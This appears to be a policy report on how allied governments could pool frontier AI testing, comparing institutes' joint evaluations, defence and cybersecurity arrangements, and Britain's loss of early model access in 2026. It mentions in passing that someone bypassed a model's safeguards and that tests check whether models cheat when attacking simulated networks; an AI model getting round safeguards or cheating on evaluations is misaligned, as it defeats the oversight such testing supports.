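The published accounts contradict each other on one finding. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) concludes that "Model E" got worse as testers raised its temperature, a setting that makes output more random, while "Model F" was not affected. AISI's shorter summary reverses the two models. This is probably a slip, but a partner who had read only the summary would have adjusted the wrong model.

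### Who did the work

Countries could take part in an exercise without running a model. Adan and colleagues found that the lead institutes ran the main tests and built the tools for analysing them, and found no record of Canada or Kenya running a model in any of the three exercises.

Kenya wrote ten new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation for the agent exercise. Singapore ran them on its own platform and set the marking rules. The automated markers were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Kenya's staff were well placed to notice errors in Kiswahili but had little control over the tool that made them.

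Adan and colleagues recommend giving every participant direct access to the models and the lead on at least one strand. Public records may leave out some of the work, and Canada may have chosen to specialise. Specialising makes sense for languages, but an institute that has only translated and annotated could not easily take over if the lead institute lost its access or funding.

### What the exercises show about common methods

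The pilot shows that institutes can reconcile their scores if they share code and full logs. Using the same benchmark was not enough, and neither was using the same prompting technique. A pool should therefore require members to share their logs and settings as well as their scores.

Singapore and South Korea later took a different approach in a joint exercise published in June 2026. They agreed on 12 everyday tasks, such as processing refunds and preparing for a new employee, and on the main features of the agents and the marking criteria. They then built separate test environments to see whether this changed the findings. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) reports that none of the three agents was fully correct and safe across all the tasks.

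The two institutes' marking method would be useful to a larger pool. They wrote narrow yes-or-no questions for each task, such as whether an email contained an API key (a kind of password used by software) rather than whether it contained "sensitive information". Countries should find it easier to agree on whether an email contains a key than on what is sensitive. The institutes also counted how often an agent failed before it reached the risky step, because an agent that never sends an email cannot leak anything in one and may look safer than it is.

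The Network's guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (NAAIMES, 2026), recommends scoring every model the same way but allows different prompts when the aim is to find out the most a model can do. Evaluators should record every change to those prompts and how it affected the results.

The guidance covers only automated tests that already exist, mostly tests of capability. It leaves out agent tests, attempts to break safeguards, human uplift studies and the interpretation of results, although much of its advice also applies to agents. AISI's simulated network attack was an agent test, so the guidance does not fully cover the kind of evaluation that governments most wanted in 2026. AISI expects the Network's next guidance to focus particularly on agents.

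The United States has kept more influence over these methods than its absence from the agent exercise suggests. The testers in that exercise used an American version of Cybench, and the 2026 guidance builds on a draft by NIST. The American institute also hosted the December 2025 meeting in San Diego, and NIST (2026) says it will keep advocating for US interests in the Network.

The three exercises do not show that governments can jointly test an unreleased model. The pilot and the multilingual exercise used open-weight models. The agent exercise included a closed model, but the testers did not describe any pre-release access. Most of the test material was public, so members had few secrets to protect, and no minister needed the results before a launch. The European Commission wrote in November 2024 that the Network's work on testing should eventually lead to "complementary testing" among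 its members. The exercises brought members closer to that, but did not require them to share the parts of testing that governments guard most closely.

### The joint American and British tests of 2024

In late 2024 the American and British AI safety institutes tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and then OpenAI's o1, and gave each company their findings before the model's release. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* describes the tests as "separate but complementary". Each institute ran its own tests, and the two worked together on methods and on interpreting the results.

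The Americans used 40 public hacking challenges. The British had 47, of which 32 were private, and published results for the ones at "apprentice" level:

| New model | US result | Best comparison model, US | British result | Best comparison model, Britain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded) | 32.5% | 35% | 36% | 29% |
| o1 | 45% | 35% | 36% | 46% |

The two institutes got opposite results both times. o1 was the best of the tested models at hacking on the American challenges, but it was well behind another model on the British ones. Some of this is probably chance. The American gap for Claude, for example, was one challenge out of 40. The tasks were also different, and o1 had trouble using tools, so the testers had to adapt their software to it. Even so, a government's impression of whether each new model was an advance would have depended on which institute it relied on.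 This is a good reason for a pool to keep at least two teams that can test independently, even though one would be cheaper.

Britain did not publish its biology findings for Claude or o1. Other allies had to wait for the public summaries, which came four weeks after Claude's release and about two weeks after o1's. In their technical report on Claude, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) warn readers not to treat the results as a sign that the model was safe or suitable for release.

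The institutes said they planned to expand this work. Their joint assessment of Kimi K3 in July 2026 was closer to pooling than the parallel tests of 2024, but the model had already launched, so neither government had to share an American company's unreleased product.

### Test ranges in defence

Armed forces have shared test facilities for decades, and NATO's naval sensor ranges, known as FORACS, are probably the closest match to AI testing. A group of allies uses ranges in Norway, Crete and the Bahamas to check the sensors on ships and submarines. Instruments track a ship's true position as it crosses the range, and staff compare the tracking data with the readings from its sonar, radar and compasses. Each navy then decides what to do about any error.

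FORACS works because it can measure every ship against the same known reference. AI testers have no true value for a model's hacking skill, but an open-weight model whose parameters never change can serve as a shared reference. If two institutes run the same tasks on it and get different scores, they know their set-ups differ and can fix this before testing anything new. The three teams in the pilot did this in effect when they compared their results on Llama.

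NATO's DIANA, an accelerator that helps start-ups develop defence technology, uses a looser arrangement. In March 2024 it had 182 affiliated test centres in 28 countries. The centres still belong to the universities, companies and public bodies that run them, so they are shared rather than pooled. An arrangement like this costs little to set up and helps a company find the right laboratory. But the number of centres does not show how much testing they do for other countries or whether a second government accepts the results.

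In 2018 a group of EU member states also tried to link their national test centres, through a project called EU Test and Evaluation Centres. It was part of Permanent Structured Cooperation, the EU's framework for joint defence projects. Sharing test centres makes sense for missile ranges and wind tunnels, which are expensive and often stand idle. AI testing has few facilities like that, and its scarcest resources are people and access to models, so linking test centres would help it less.

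### A worked example: testing for hacking ability

Suppose five allied governments want to know whether a new closed model could take over a company's computer network without human help. The developer plans to release the model in four weeks and has given one of the governments' institutes access to it.

| Part | Mark | What the governments could do |
|---|---|---|
| Software and methods | Poolable now | Use the same version of Inspect, with the same token budget and scoring rules |
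| Public test sets | Poolable now | Divide up Cybench and Intercode, and check them for bugs |
| Private test sets | Poolable among a few | Lend them to one or two trusted institutes |
| Simulated networks | Poolable among a few | Let one institute host them for its closest partners |
| Specialist staff | Poolable among a few | Form a small joint team to read the logs |
| Classified knowledge of threats | National | Turn some of it into unclassified tasks |
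| Access to the model | National | Send tasks to the institute that has access |
| Final judgement of risk | National | Compare conclusions after each government has reached its own |

Before the model arrives, the five governments' institutes should each run a few tasks on the same open-weight model and compare logs until their scores agree. The teams in the 2024 pilot met weekly over October and November, so doing this for the first time during a four-week test would use up much of the time.

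The public tests would be a useful first check but probably not a hard one. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about a third of the American institute's public challenges in 2024, and models have become much better at hacking since. The governments would learn more from private tests and simulated networks. A simulated network is easy to copy, but each copy reveals the whole attack path, so only a few partners should have one.

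Reading logs is the easiest way to involve more people. In the agent exercise, staff from Canada, Kenya and South Korea analysed logs of hacking tests that other institutes had run. The logs of an unreleased model are more sensitive, so the developer would probably have to approve each reader. Someone still has to read them, because a score alone does not show whether the model failed at hacking or was looking for a file that did not exist.

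The four governments without access could send their own tasks to the institute that has it, much as Kenya sent tasks to Singapore. This would let a government ask about the systems it worries about most, such as the software in its hospitals. But it could not itself rerun a test that gave a surprising result, and it might have to reveal a weakness to ask the question.

An open-weight model would make the same test much easier to pool. All five institutes could download it, run the public tests on their own machines and repeat any test whose result looked wrong, though each would still decide for itself how concerning the results were.

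## Choosing who runs the pool

Once governments know which parts of AI testing to pool, they need to decide who assigns the work and settles disagreements. Armed forces and cybersecurity agencies use four arrangements they could follow. Countries can divide roles among themselves, put resources under a joint command, set up a common agency, or test separately and accept one another's results.

### Role specialisation: the Belgian and Dutch navies

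The Belgian and Dutch navies have worked together since 1948, when their governments agreed to put them under a single command in wartime. A formal agreement that also covers peacetime followed in 1996, according to the Dutch Ministry of Defence's *The Belgian and Netherlands navies under 1 command*. The commander of the Dutch navy runs a joint staff in Den Helder, with a Belgian deputy. Each country still owns its ships, and the two have agreed which ships the joint staff may use.

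The Belgian and Dutch navies divide the supporting work by type of ship. The Netherlands trains frigate crews and maintains the frigates for both navies, and Belgium does the same for minehunters. This is practical because both navies use the same types of ship. The Dutch research institute Clingendael (2012) describes the lack of common equipment as a major obstacle to joint maintenance and training in other defence partnerships.

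Neither country could easily leave. If the Netherlands withdrew, Belgium would keep its two frigates but would need its own instructors, workshops and spare parts to keep them at sea. If Belgium withdrew, the Dutch would have the same problem with their minehunters. Belgium probably has more to lose, since the joint headquarters is also in the Netherlands. According to *Vice Admiral Rob Kramer is Inspector of the Dutch Navy*, an article in the German naval magazine marineforum, Belgium increasingly feared in the late 1990s that it could not maintain its naval capacities.

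The two countries kept this division when replacing their ships. The Netherlands leads the purchase of new frigates for both navies, according to Shephard Media's *Belgian-Dutch intent goes beyond joint ship procurement*. Belgium leads the purchase of the new minehunting ships, under a ten-year contract that the defence publisher Janes valued at almost €2 billion. Each government depends on the other for ships it needs, which gives it a good reason to do its own part well. In 2025 they were planning further joint purchases, according to SWZ|Maritime's *Belgium and Netherlands to boost naval ties* (2025).

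AI security institutes could specialise by risk in a similar way. Testing for hacking ability takes security engineers and simulated networks, while testing for help with biological weapons takes biologists. A small institute that tries to do both may do neither well. Some specialisation would follow from the expertise countries already have. For example, few allies have nuclear weapons experts who could tell whether a model's answer about bomb design was dangerous.

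However, institutes that specialise by risk would all need access to the same model, often in the same few weeks. Belgium can repair a minehunter whether or not the Dutch have a frigate in dock, but a biology team cannot test a model that the developer has shared only with the hacking team. A government that gave up hacking tests altogether would also have nobody who could judge its partner's work, which matters because the American and British institutes reached opposite results on hacking for both models they tested in 2024.

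Giving each risk a lead institute and a second one that repeats some of the tests would be safer than relying on one institute per risk. With five institutes and five risks, this would take ten teams, compared with five if each risk had one institute and 25 if every institute tested for every risk.

### A joint command: European Air Transport Command

The European Air Transport Command (EATC), based in Eindhoven, runs military transport, refuelling and medical evacuation flights for Belgium, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Spain. In 2021 it had just over 200 staff and about 170 aircraft of more than 20 types. The aircraft stay at national bases, but members hand over the authority to plan, assign and control their flights, so a French or Dutch aircraft might carry out a German request for transport.

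A government can take an aircraft back from EATC at any time, on its own and without explanation. Andreas Schick, then EATC's commander, wrote in Military Technology's *European Air Transport Command* (2021) that because of this provision, members transferred the vast majority of their aircraft from the start. Each member also has a senior representative at the headquarters with a "red card" to enforce national limits, for instance if a government does not want its aircraft to carry weapons into a particular conflict, according to Military Technology's *EATC* (2021).

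Leaving altogether would be harder for the few members that closed their own air transport commands and now rely entirely on Eindhoven. They would have to rebuild a planning staff before they could run their fleets alone.

EATC saves flying hours mainly by combining flights. If two countries each plan to send a half-empty aircraft to the same place, EATC can send one full aircraft instead. The German armed forces' *European Air Transport Command* describes this as avoiding parallel and empty flights. The total saving is harder to establish because much of the praise for EATC comes from its own officers. A fair measure would compare the hours members flew to move the same amount of cargo before and after joining.

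EATC had also not achieved everything it wanted by 2021. In 2018 it had identified a chance to run a shared shuttle to common theatres of operation, but it had not yet tried this, partly because of the pandemic. Schick also wanted members to accept one another's certification of aircrew and maintenance more widely, which they still did not fully do after a decade of flying together.

In an AI version, testers would remain employees of their own institutes, and a small joint staff would assign an agreed part of their time. When a developer offered a new model, the staff would decide which team examined which risk, probably within a day or two, because governments would not have to negotiate every assignment. An institute could use a red card to keep its people off a test of a model from its own country, or to withhold a test task that would reveal a weakness in its power grid.

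Immediate withdrawal would do more damage in AI testing than in air transport, because testers recalled halfway through a test take what they have learned about the model with them, whereas a recalled aircraft is useful to its owner again as soon as it lands. Members could keep the right to leave at any time but agree to let their staff finish tests they had started. The joint staff would also have no authority over access to a closed model, since that permission belongs to the developer and an institute cannot transfer it.

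Setting up a joint command can take a long time. The idea for EATC dates from 1999, but the command did not open until September 2010, with four members. An AI pool would need far less equipment and could start as an informal agreement between institutes, but governments should not assume they can create a joint command in time for the next model.

### A common agency: OCCAR

OCCAR, the Organisation for Joint Armament Cooperation, is an agency in Bonn that manages weapons projects for several European governments. Britain, France, Germany and Italy founded it in 1996, and Belgium and Spain joined later. The governments decide what they need and which of them will take part. OCCAR then negotiates the contract and supervises the manufacturer, which deals with one customer instead of several.

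Participants in each OCCAR project agree on their own decision-making rules, within guidelines from OCCAR's board. Under an amendment to OCCAR's founding convention (OCCAR, 2025), each founding member starts with ten votes, and existing members decide how many a newcomer gets. Members must agree unanimously unless the convention specifies another way to decide.

OCCAR's members also tried to avoid the kind of workshare dispute that later helped end FCAS. They gave up *juste retour* (fair return), the principle that a country's companies should get as much work from each project as its government pays for. They now look for a rough balance across all projects over several years. OCCAR's *Policies & Methods* explains that rigid shares had reduced the benefits of competition and cooperation.

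One of OCCAR's successes was buying the A330 tankers that a group of allies owns jointly. The A330 tanker is a converted airliner that other air forces were already flying. OCCAR placed the first order in 2016, and the first aircraft arrived in 2020, as planned.

The A400M transport aircraft went much worse. In 2003 OCCAR ordered 180 for seven countries, with deliveries due from 2009. The first arrived in 2013, and the customers had to provide about €3.5 billion more to keep the project going and cut their order to 170. One cause was the engine, a completely new design that governments had wanted from European companies. Having one agency in charge did not remove the risk of developing an aircraft and its engine at the same time. Several EATC members now fly the A400M.

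An AI testing agency could commission resources that institutes need for several years. For example, it could pay a contractor to build and maintain a simulated hospital network for the participating governments to use. OCCAR's project-by-project membership would suit AI testing well, because governments do not all worry about the same risks. A different group of members could commission biology tests.

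The A400M is a reason to start with something that already works. An agency could improve a simulated network that one institute has already used, rather than spend three years building an ambitious new one that might be too easy for the best models by the time it was ready.

A common agency would be less useful for testing a new model within four weeks. It would need a legal basis, a budget, and rules for hiring and secrecy before it could test anything. OCCAR did not gain legal status until 2001, more than four years after its founding. Placing a small project office inside an existing institute or international organisation would be faster, but members would have to accept the host's rules.

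### Mutual recognition: Common Criteria and SOG-IS

Common Criteria is an international standard for testing the security of products such as firewalls and smart cards. The developer describes the product, the threats to it and the features that should protect it. A licensed laboratory then tests those claims. A certification body, usually part of the government, supervises the laboratory and issues a certificate if it is satisfied.

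Other governments in the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement accept the certificate without repeating the tests. A group of European governments has a closer agreement called SOG-IS, named after the committee of senior officials that created it. One stated aim of SOG-IS's *Mutual Recognition Agreement of Information Technology Security Evaluation Certificates* (2010) is to end the burden of duplicate evaluations.

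Common Criteria has seven assurance levels. A higher level means that the laboratory examined the product more thoroughly, which is not the same as the product being more secure. Governments accept foreign certificates only up to a certain level, and the limit depends on the agreement:

| Agreement | Highest level accepted | Countries issuing certificates that the others accept |
|---|---|---|
| Common Criteria | 2, or 4 where members have agreed detailed requirements for that type of product | More than a dozen |
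| SOG-IS, most products (2014) | 4 | Eight |
| SOG-IS, smart cards and similar devices (2014) | 7 | Five: Britain, France, Germany, the Netherlands and Spain |

Common Criteria's *Certified Products* explains that members still recognize a higher certificate issued abroad, but treat the product as if it had reached only the lower level.

The 1999 version of the SOG-IS agreement accepted certificates up to level 7 from Britain, France and Germany, and later from the Netherlands, according to *European recognition of Information Technology Security Evaluation Criteria (ITSEC)/Common Criteria (CC) certificates* by BSI, Germany's cybersecurity agency. In 2010 the members lowered the general limit to level 4. They kept level 7 for smart cards, where a certification body has to give extra proof of its competence. *International Agreements*, by France's cybersecurity agency ANSSI, lists a second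 such category, hardware with a protective casing, such as payment terminals.

The limit exists largely because thorough testing depends on judgement. The SOG-IS agreement acknowledges that even the most carefully written criteria cannot cover every situation. Much of the work at low levels is checking documents and running standard tests, but at high levels a laboratory has to attack the product as a skilled hacker would, so the result depends much more on who does the testing. Smart cards are similar enough that laboratories can agree on a list of attacks to try.

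Secrecy is another limit. A SOG-IS member may refuse a foreign certificate for a product it wants to use to protect classified information. Governments would probably want a similar exception for AI tests, which often deal with weapons and national security.

Certification bodies have to monitor their own laboratories, and the other members check the certification bodies. Before a new national scheme can issue certificates, a team from other countries visits it for two weeks and reviews at least two of its evaluations, according to Common Criteria's *Operating Procedures* (2004). In SOG-IS, all members must also agree to admit a new certification body. At least two experienced members should then reassess it at least every five years. If members still disagree about a certificate after discussion, any of them can refuse to recognise it.

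The EU has since turned much of this into law. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/482* (2024) replaced the national schemes with a common EU scheme based on SOG-IS in February 2025. A country outside the EU that wants the EU to recognise its certificates must now sign an agreement with the EU as a whole. It also needs an independent public authority with investigative powers and a system of penalties.

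### Could governments accept each other's AI test results?

Results are not yet comparable enough for one government to accept another's conclusion that a model is unlikely to be dangerous. The teams in the Network's 2024 pilot had to compare code before their scores agreed even on school maths problems, and harder tests leave more room for differences.

AI testers also have a less clearly defined task than Common Criteria laboratories. A firewall's developer lists what the firewall should do, and the laboratory checks the firewall against that list. AI developers cannot fully list what their models can do, which is partly why governments want the tests.

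Governments could begin by accepting only partners' findings that a model has a dangerous capability, and act on these well before they are willing to rely on findings that it lacks one. If a partner's logs show that a model took over a simulated network without cheating, that remains true even if another team fails to repeat it. A finding that the model could not do it is much weaker evidence, because better elicitation might have changed the result.

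They could then set levels of recognition, as Common Criteria does. The lowest might cover automated tests that institutes run with the same software and settings, for which the Network already has guidance. Expert red teaming and tests of weapons knowledge would need a higher level, open only to institutes that had examined each other's work. The two-week visit is a good model for these examinations, since visitors could watch most of a short AI evaluation.

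AI test results should also expire much sooner than security certificates, which can last up to five years in the EU scheme. A new way of prompting a model can reveal abilities that earlier testers missed, even if the model has not changed. Each result should at least state the exact version of the model and how much computing power the testers used, so that other governments can tell when the result is out of date.

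### The four arrangements compared

| | Who decides | Speed | Who can leave | What a member loses by leaving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role specialisation | Each country leads on its own part | Fast for routine work, slow to change roles | Either partner, but rebuilding takes years | Everything the partner did for it |
| Joint command | A commander, under a committee of members | Fast once it is running | Any member, at once | Partners' help, and planning staff if it closed its own |
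| Common agency | The governments in each project | Slow | Any member, but running contracts make it costly | Its say in projects, and possibly money already spent |
| Mutual recognition | Each country, for its own tests | As fast as national testing | Any member, easily | Foreign acceptance of its results |

A joint command is probably the best choice for urgent tests of new models. It can assign people quickly, and members can contribute without giving up their own institutes. A common agency suits tools that take longer to build. Pure role specialisation is the least safe option because a government would lose all its testing for a particular risk if the partner responsible for it withdrew.

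Mutual recognition is the easiest arrangement to leave, and Britain has partly left it. Britain stopped issuing Common Criteria certificates in October 2019 but still accepts those from other members, according to *Common Criteria*, from its National Cyber Security Centre. New Zealand made the same change in 2021, according to Common Criteria's *News and Events*. Both countries can still buy certified products, so they lost little as buyers. The remaining issuers have to do the testing that others give up.

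### Could Britain act as lead nation?

As lead nation, Britain would do most of the difficult testing and share the results with its partners, who would not have to wait for a new organisation to be set up. It is the obvious candidate outside the United States because it has access to Mythos Preview, coordinates the Network and has led joint hacking tests.

The main objection is that every partner would depend on Britain's early access to American models, which lapsed in September 2026 for 17 days, longer than some evaluations take.

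Britain could also lose interest. The NCSC stopped issuing certificates after concluding that this was "no longer an appropriate use of our resources". Other countries could still issue them, so the arrangement survived. If only Britain could run an AI pool's hardest tests, its partners would have no replacement.

Britain being outside the EU adds a further difficulty. EU governments might want results that the EU AI Office could use as evidence, but AISI is not a regulator. If the EU set the same conditions for AI tests as for security certificates, Britain would need an authority that could penalise those who broke the rules.

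Britain could still lead on testing for hacking risks, where its record is strongest, while another country led on a risk that Britain also cares about. As with Belgium and the Netherlands, this would give Britain a reason to stay in the pool. Britain should also agree to give long notice before stopping its work, and to keep a second institute supplied with working copies of its tests.

### A small group or a wide one

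The best argument for a small group is that members can share more. In SOG-IS, five countries accept one another's most demanding smart card tests, while the much larger Common Criteria group generally accepts tests only up to level 2. EATC and OCCAR each started with four members. Four institutes form six pairs that need to trust each other's work, while ten form 45. Developers would probably be more willing to show an unreleased model to three or four institutes than to ten.

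A wide group would have more languages, more local knowledge and more bargaining power with developers. It could also respond better to a warning. If four governments find that a model can attack hospitals, many others need to believe them quickly, and they are more likely to if they helped choose the testing methods. A wide group is also less likely to collapse if one member leaves.

Governments can combine the two by having a few members test and many accept the results. Common Criteria and SOG-IS both let countries join without issuing certificates. EATC also helps non-members. During the pandemic, its members sponsored requests for countries including Georgia, Tunisia and South Korea. A member of a small AI pool could similarly sponsor a test for a government outside it, for example a test in that country's language.

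Countries that only accept results may never learn to test, just as Canada and Kenya apparently never ran a model in the Network's exercises. A pool therefore needs a clear route from accepting results to producing them. SOG-IS had five recognised certification bodies in 2010 and added those of Italy, Norway and Sweden by 2013. In 2013 Spain also gained the right to issue top-level smart card certificates that the other members would accept. A new institute such as Germany's could join an AI pool by accepting results, then contribute its own once partners had reviewed two of its evaluations.

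Members that only accept results would still want a say. Every SOG-IS member has a seat on the management committee, and changes to the agreement need unanimous consent. Requiring unanimity would be too slow for AI test settings, which may need changing with each new generation of models. An AI pool could require it for admitting new testing institutes but leave test settings to the institutes that run the tests, provided they publish the reasons for each change.

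## Securing access to models and keeping national control

A government that joins an AI testing pool risks its independence in two ways. A partner may withhold something the pool needs, as Washington did when it asked American companies to keep new models from Britain in September 2026. The pool may also commit a member to decisions it disagrees with, or stop it from acting alone. NATO had such a disagreement in 2011 over its jointly owned AWACS radar aircraft.

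### Germany and NATO's radar aircraft in 2011

The AWACS fleet is one of the most fully pooled military capabilities. Its multinational crews fly from Geilenkirchen in western Germany, and about a third of the crew members were German in 2011.

In March of that year the UN Security Council authorised military action to protect civilians in Libya. Germany abstained. NATO decides by consensus, so Germany could have stopped the alliance from taking over the campaign, but it let the operation go ahead and kept its own forces out. It withdrew its ships from NATO operations in the Mediterranean and took 60 to 70 crew members off the radar aircraft there.

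The fleet kept flying with crews from other countries, and Britain, France and the United States also sent their own radar aircraft. Germany had earlier declined to join AWACS flights over Afghanistan, but on 25 March its parliament, the Bundestag, approved up to 300 personnel for them to free other countries' crews for Libya. NATO coped partly because it had another mission that Germany was willing to join and allies with spare aircraft and trained crews, both of which a smaller pool might have lacked.

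Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled in 1994 that the government needs the Bundestag's approval before it sends soldiers on an armed operation, and a 2005 law sets out the procedure. In an emergency the government can send them first and ask afterwards, but it has to bring them home if the Bundestag refuses. In 2008 the court ruled that the government should have asked the Bundestag before letting German AWACS crews help guard Turkish airspace during the Iraq war in 2003, because the crews could well have become involved in fighting.

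German crews therefore could not have stayed on duty over Libya while their government decided what to do. The government would have had to ask parliament for a mandate, and it did not want one. German crews must stay out of an armed operation unless parliament agrees, which is stricter than the red card at the European Air Transport Command, where aircraft fly unless a member objects.

Joint ownership guaranteed NATO the aircraft but not the crews. Stronger wording in the AWACS agreements would not have helped much, because a government cannot promise its partners something that its constitution leaves to parliament. In 2015, a commission under the former defence minister Volker Rühe tried to address this by proposing that the government report to the Bundestag every year on the allied capabilities that depend on German forces. Members of parliament could still refuse a deployment, but they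 would know how their refusal would affect Germany's partners.

### Letting members refuse without stopping the pool

Parliaments are unlikely to insist on approving each test, because AI testers do not go into combat. Governments could still have reasons to pull out of a test, for instance if one of their own companies made the model. Before joining, each government should tell the others which tests it might have to refuse and who at home could force it to refuse. The pool can then avoid relying on that government alone for those tests.

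A pool should also find out whether it can manage without its largest contributor. The other institutes could test this at little expense by running one practice evaluation a year on an open-weight model without that contributor's help. If none of them could operate the simulated networks or read the logs, they would learn this at a time when it did no harm.

Germany's offer of crews for Afghanistan is also worth copying. If France did not want to help test a model from the French company Mistral, French staff could take over other work from the institutes testing it. The pool would lose less, and members would have less reason to suspect that a refusal was a way to avoid work.

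The opposite problem arises when one member wants to act and the others do not. Britain and France could have used their own radar aircraft over Libya whatever NATO decided, because they had paid to keep them. A country that owned only a share of the NATO fleet would have needed NATO's agreement. To keep the same independence in an AI pool, a member would need a few good testers at home and the right to act on what they find.

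Suppose a pool finds that a new model can shut down a common type of hospital network, and most members want to give the developer a month to fix the problem. A government whose hospitals use that network may want to warn them the same day. If the pool's rules required everyone to agree first, any one member could delay the warning and leave those hospitals unprotected. The agreement should leave each government free to warn its own organisations or restrict a model, even if it must keep the test details confidential. Mölling's warning that pooling curtails sovereignty would then apply mainly to the testing itself.

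This freedom may lead a developer to share less if it thinks that any one of ten governments could act on a preliminary result. A short waiting period, perhaps two or three days, would give the developer time to point out mistakes, and members could skip it when the danger was urgent.

### How Britain lost and regained early access

Carnegie Endowment (2026) attributes Britain's early access to Anthropic's Mythos models to the trust that AISI had earned. By the spring of 2026, however, access no longer depended only on Britain and the companies. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026), citing the New York Times, reports that in early May some US officials wanted their government to have first access to new models, but not the power to block releases. The executive order of 2 June created a voluntary version of such an arrangement.

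Ten days later Washington forced Anthropic to restrict access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes an export control directive that barred all foreign nationals from the models, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company complied by switching the models off for everyone. The letter gave few details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that someone had found a way to bypass Fable's safeguards, and argued that the method was narrow and exposed no capabilities that other public models lacked.

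Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter. AISI and the US government had both helped to test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before its launch, but Britain still lost access along with everyone else.

The British government spent a weekend lobbying for an exemption. According to Stan (2026), in *Trump rejects UK plea for Anthropic AI ban exemption*, a single anonymous source close to President Trump told the Telegraph that it had "zero chance". Britain did not get a quick exemption. The Commerce Department lifted the controls around the end of June, still without explaining them (Zafar, 2026, *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access*). Anthropic then restored Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations with the US government's approval, according to the notices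 in Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

The administration also put pressure on OpenAI that month, asking it to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) cited a single anonymous source and called this the first such request before a launch. OpenAI complied and soon confirmed the arrangement publicly, but it objected that this kind of process should not "become the long-term default", according to *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them*.

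There is weaker evidence that Anthropic and OpenAI then began to need government approval for the lists of partners who could use their strongest hacking models. CNBC reported this in July, but Constantin (2026) notes in *The White House is now deciding who gets access* that the claim came from two anonymous people and that the White House called participation voluntary. Both accounts could be true if the companies felt unable to say no.

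Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without giving it to AISI. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) describes this as the first time the company had bypassed the British testers. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that the institute did not have the model. Anthropic's announcement limited access to American organisations and said it was working with the US government to add international partners as quickly as possible. This suggests that Washington influenced the decision, but Anthropic did not explicitly blame it. AISI had not lost access to every American company's models, since it tested OpenAI's new model, Astra, in the same week.

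On 22 September, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched two GPT-6 models (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). Two days later, Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to keep new models from AISI until the US government had tested them. Politico's sources were one person familiar with the matter and one senior official, according to *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026), a Reuters story. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity.

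A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). The two companies declined to comment. People in both governments described the request, so it is fairly certain that it was made, but its exact wording and date are not public.

The American official's reasons were that Washington wanted to make sure US systems were secure before it shared the models with partners, and that it was entitled to go first "because they're American companies". The official added that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. That claim is hard to reconcile with Fable 5, which AISI and the US government both tested before its launch. It fits the test of Astra only if American agencies had already finished with that model.

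On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its decision. OpenAI, Anthropic and the president's representatives did not immediately respond to Reuters' questions, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, adds that the Telegraph credited lobbying by Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, and that the change also covered Google DeepMind. The credit to Narayan is the least certain part of the account, since governments tend to claim credit for such successes.

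Butcher also writes that the White House had "ordered" the companies to stop sharing models and that this led Anthropic to hold back Mythos 5.1. Reuters calls it a request. If the order or request did lead to Anthropic's decision, officials must have issued it by 1 September, more than three weeks before anyone reported it.

The usual figure of 17 days without access is the time between the two newspaper reports. For Mythos 5.1 the gap began at launch, so it lasted about 40 days even if AISI received the model as soon as the Telegraph's story appeared. The reversal allowed companies to share their models with Britain but did not require them to.

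### What each side can legally demand

Britain relies only on voluntary agreements, which can be loose. In the passage The Stack quotes from Britain's 2025 memorandum of understanding with Anthropic, the two sides agree to "foster the continued responsible development and deployment of AI". A company could keep that promise without handing over a model before release. Such memoranda are also not usually legally binding.

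Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that only legislation would change AISI's position. Parliament could give it stronger powers, for example by making testing a condition of selling a model in Britain. But a British law could not make an American company break American export controls, so in a dispute like the one in June the company would probably leave the British market until the two governments settled it.

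The EU has much stronger powers on paper. Its AI Act has placed duties on the developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and the AI Office has been able to enforce them since August 2026. The office can demand documents from a developer. If these don't show whether the developer is following the law, or if the office suspects a serious risk across the EU, it can test the model itself. It can require access through the developer's API or by other technical means, including to source code, and it can appoint independent experts to do the testing. It can also have a model restricted or withdrawn. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

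The Act covers models that companies place on the EU market, so it probably doesn't cover a model offered only to American organisations, as Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 was at launch. The office's testing power is also mainly for investigating models already on sale. Developers that signed the EU's code of practice, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, agreed to give the office a safety report by the time they release one of their most capable models. The office can question that report, but doing so is not equivalent to having access to the model for two weeks before launch.

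The AI Office has had its enforcement powers for only four months, so there is little record of how it uses them. In July 2026, shortly before the powers took effect, the EU was relying on negotiated access to American models such as Mythos, according to Euronews' *Brussels pitches AI cybersecurity plan amid dependence on US models* (2026). The office may well continue to negotiate first. A developer can help testers get the most out of a model, but it may do only what the law requires if it is forced to comply.

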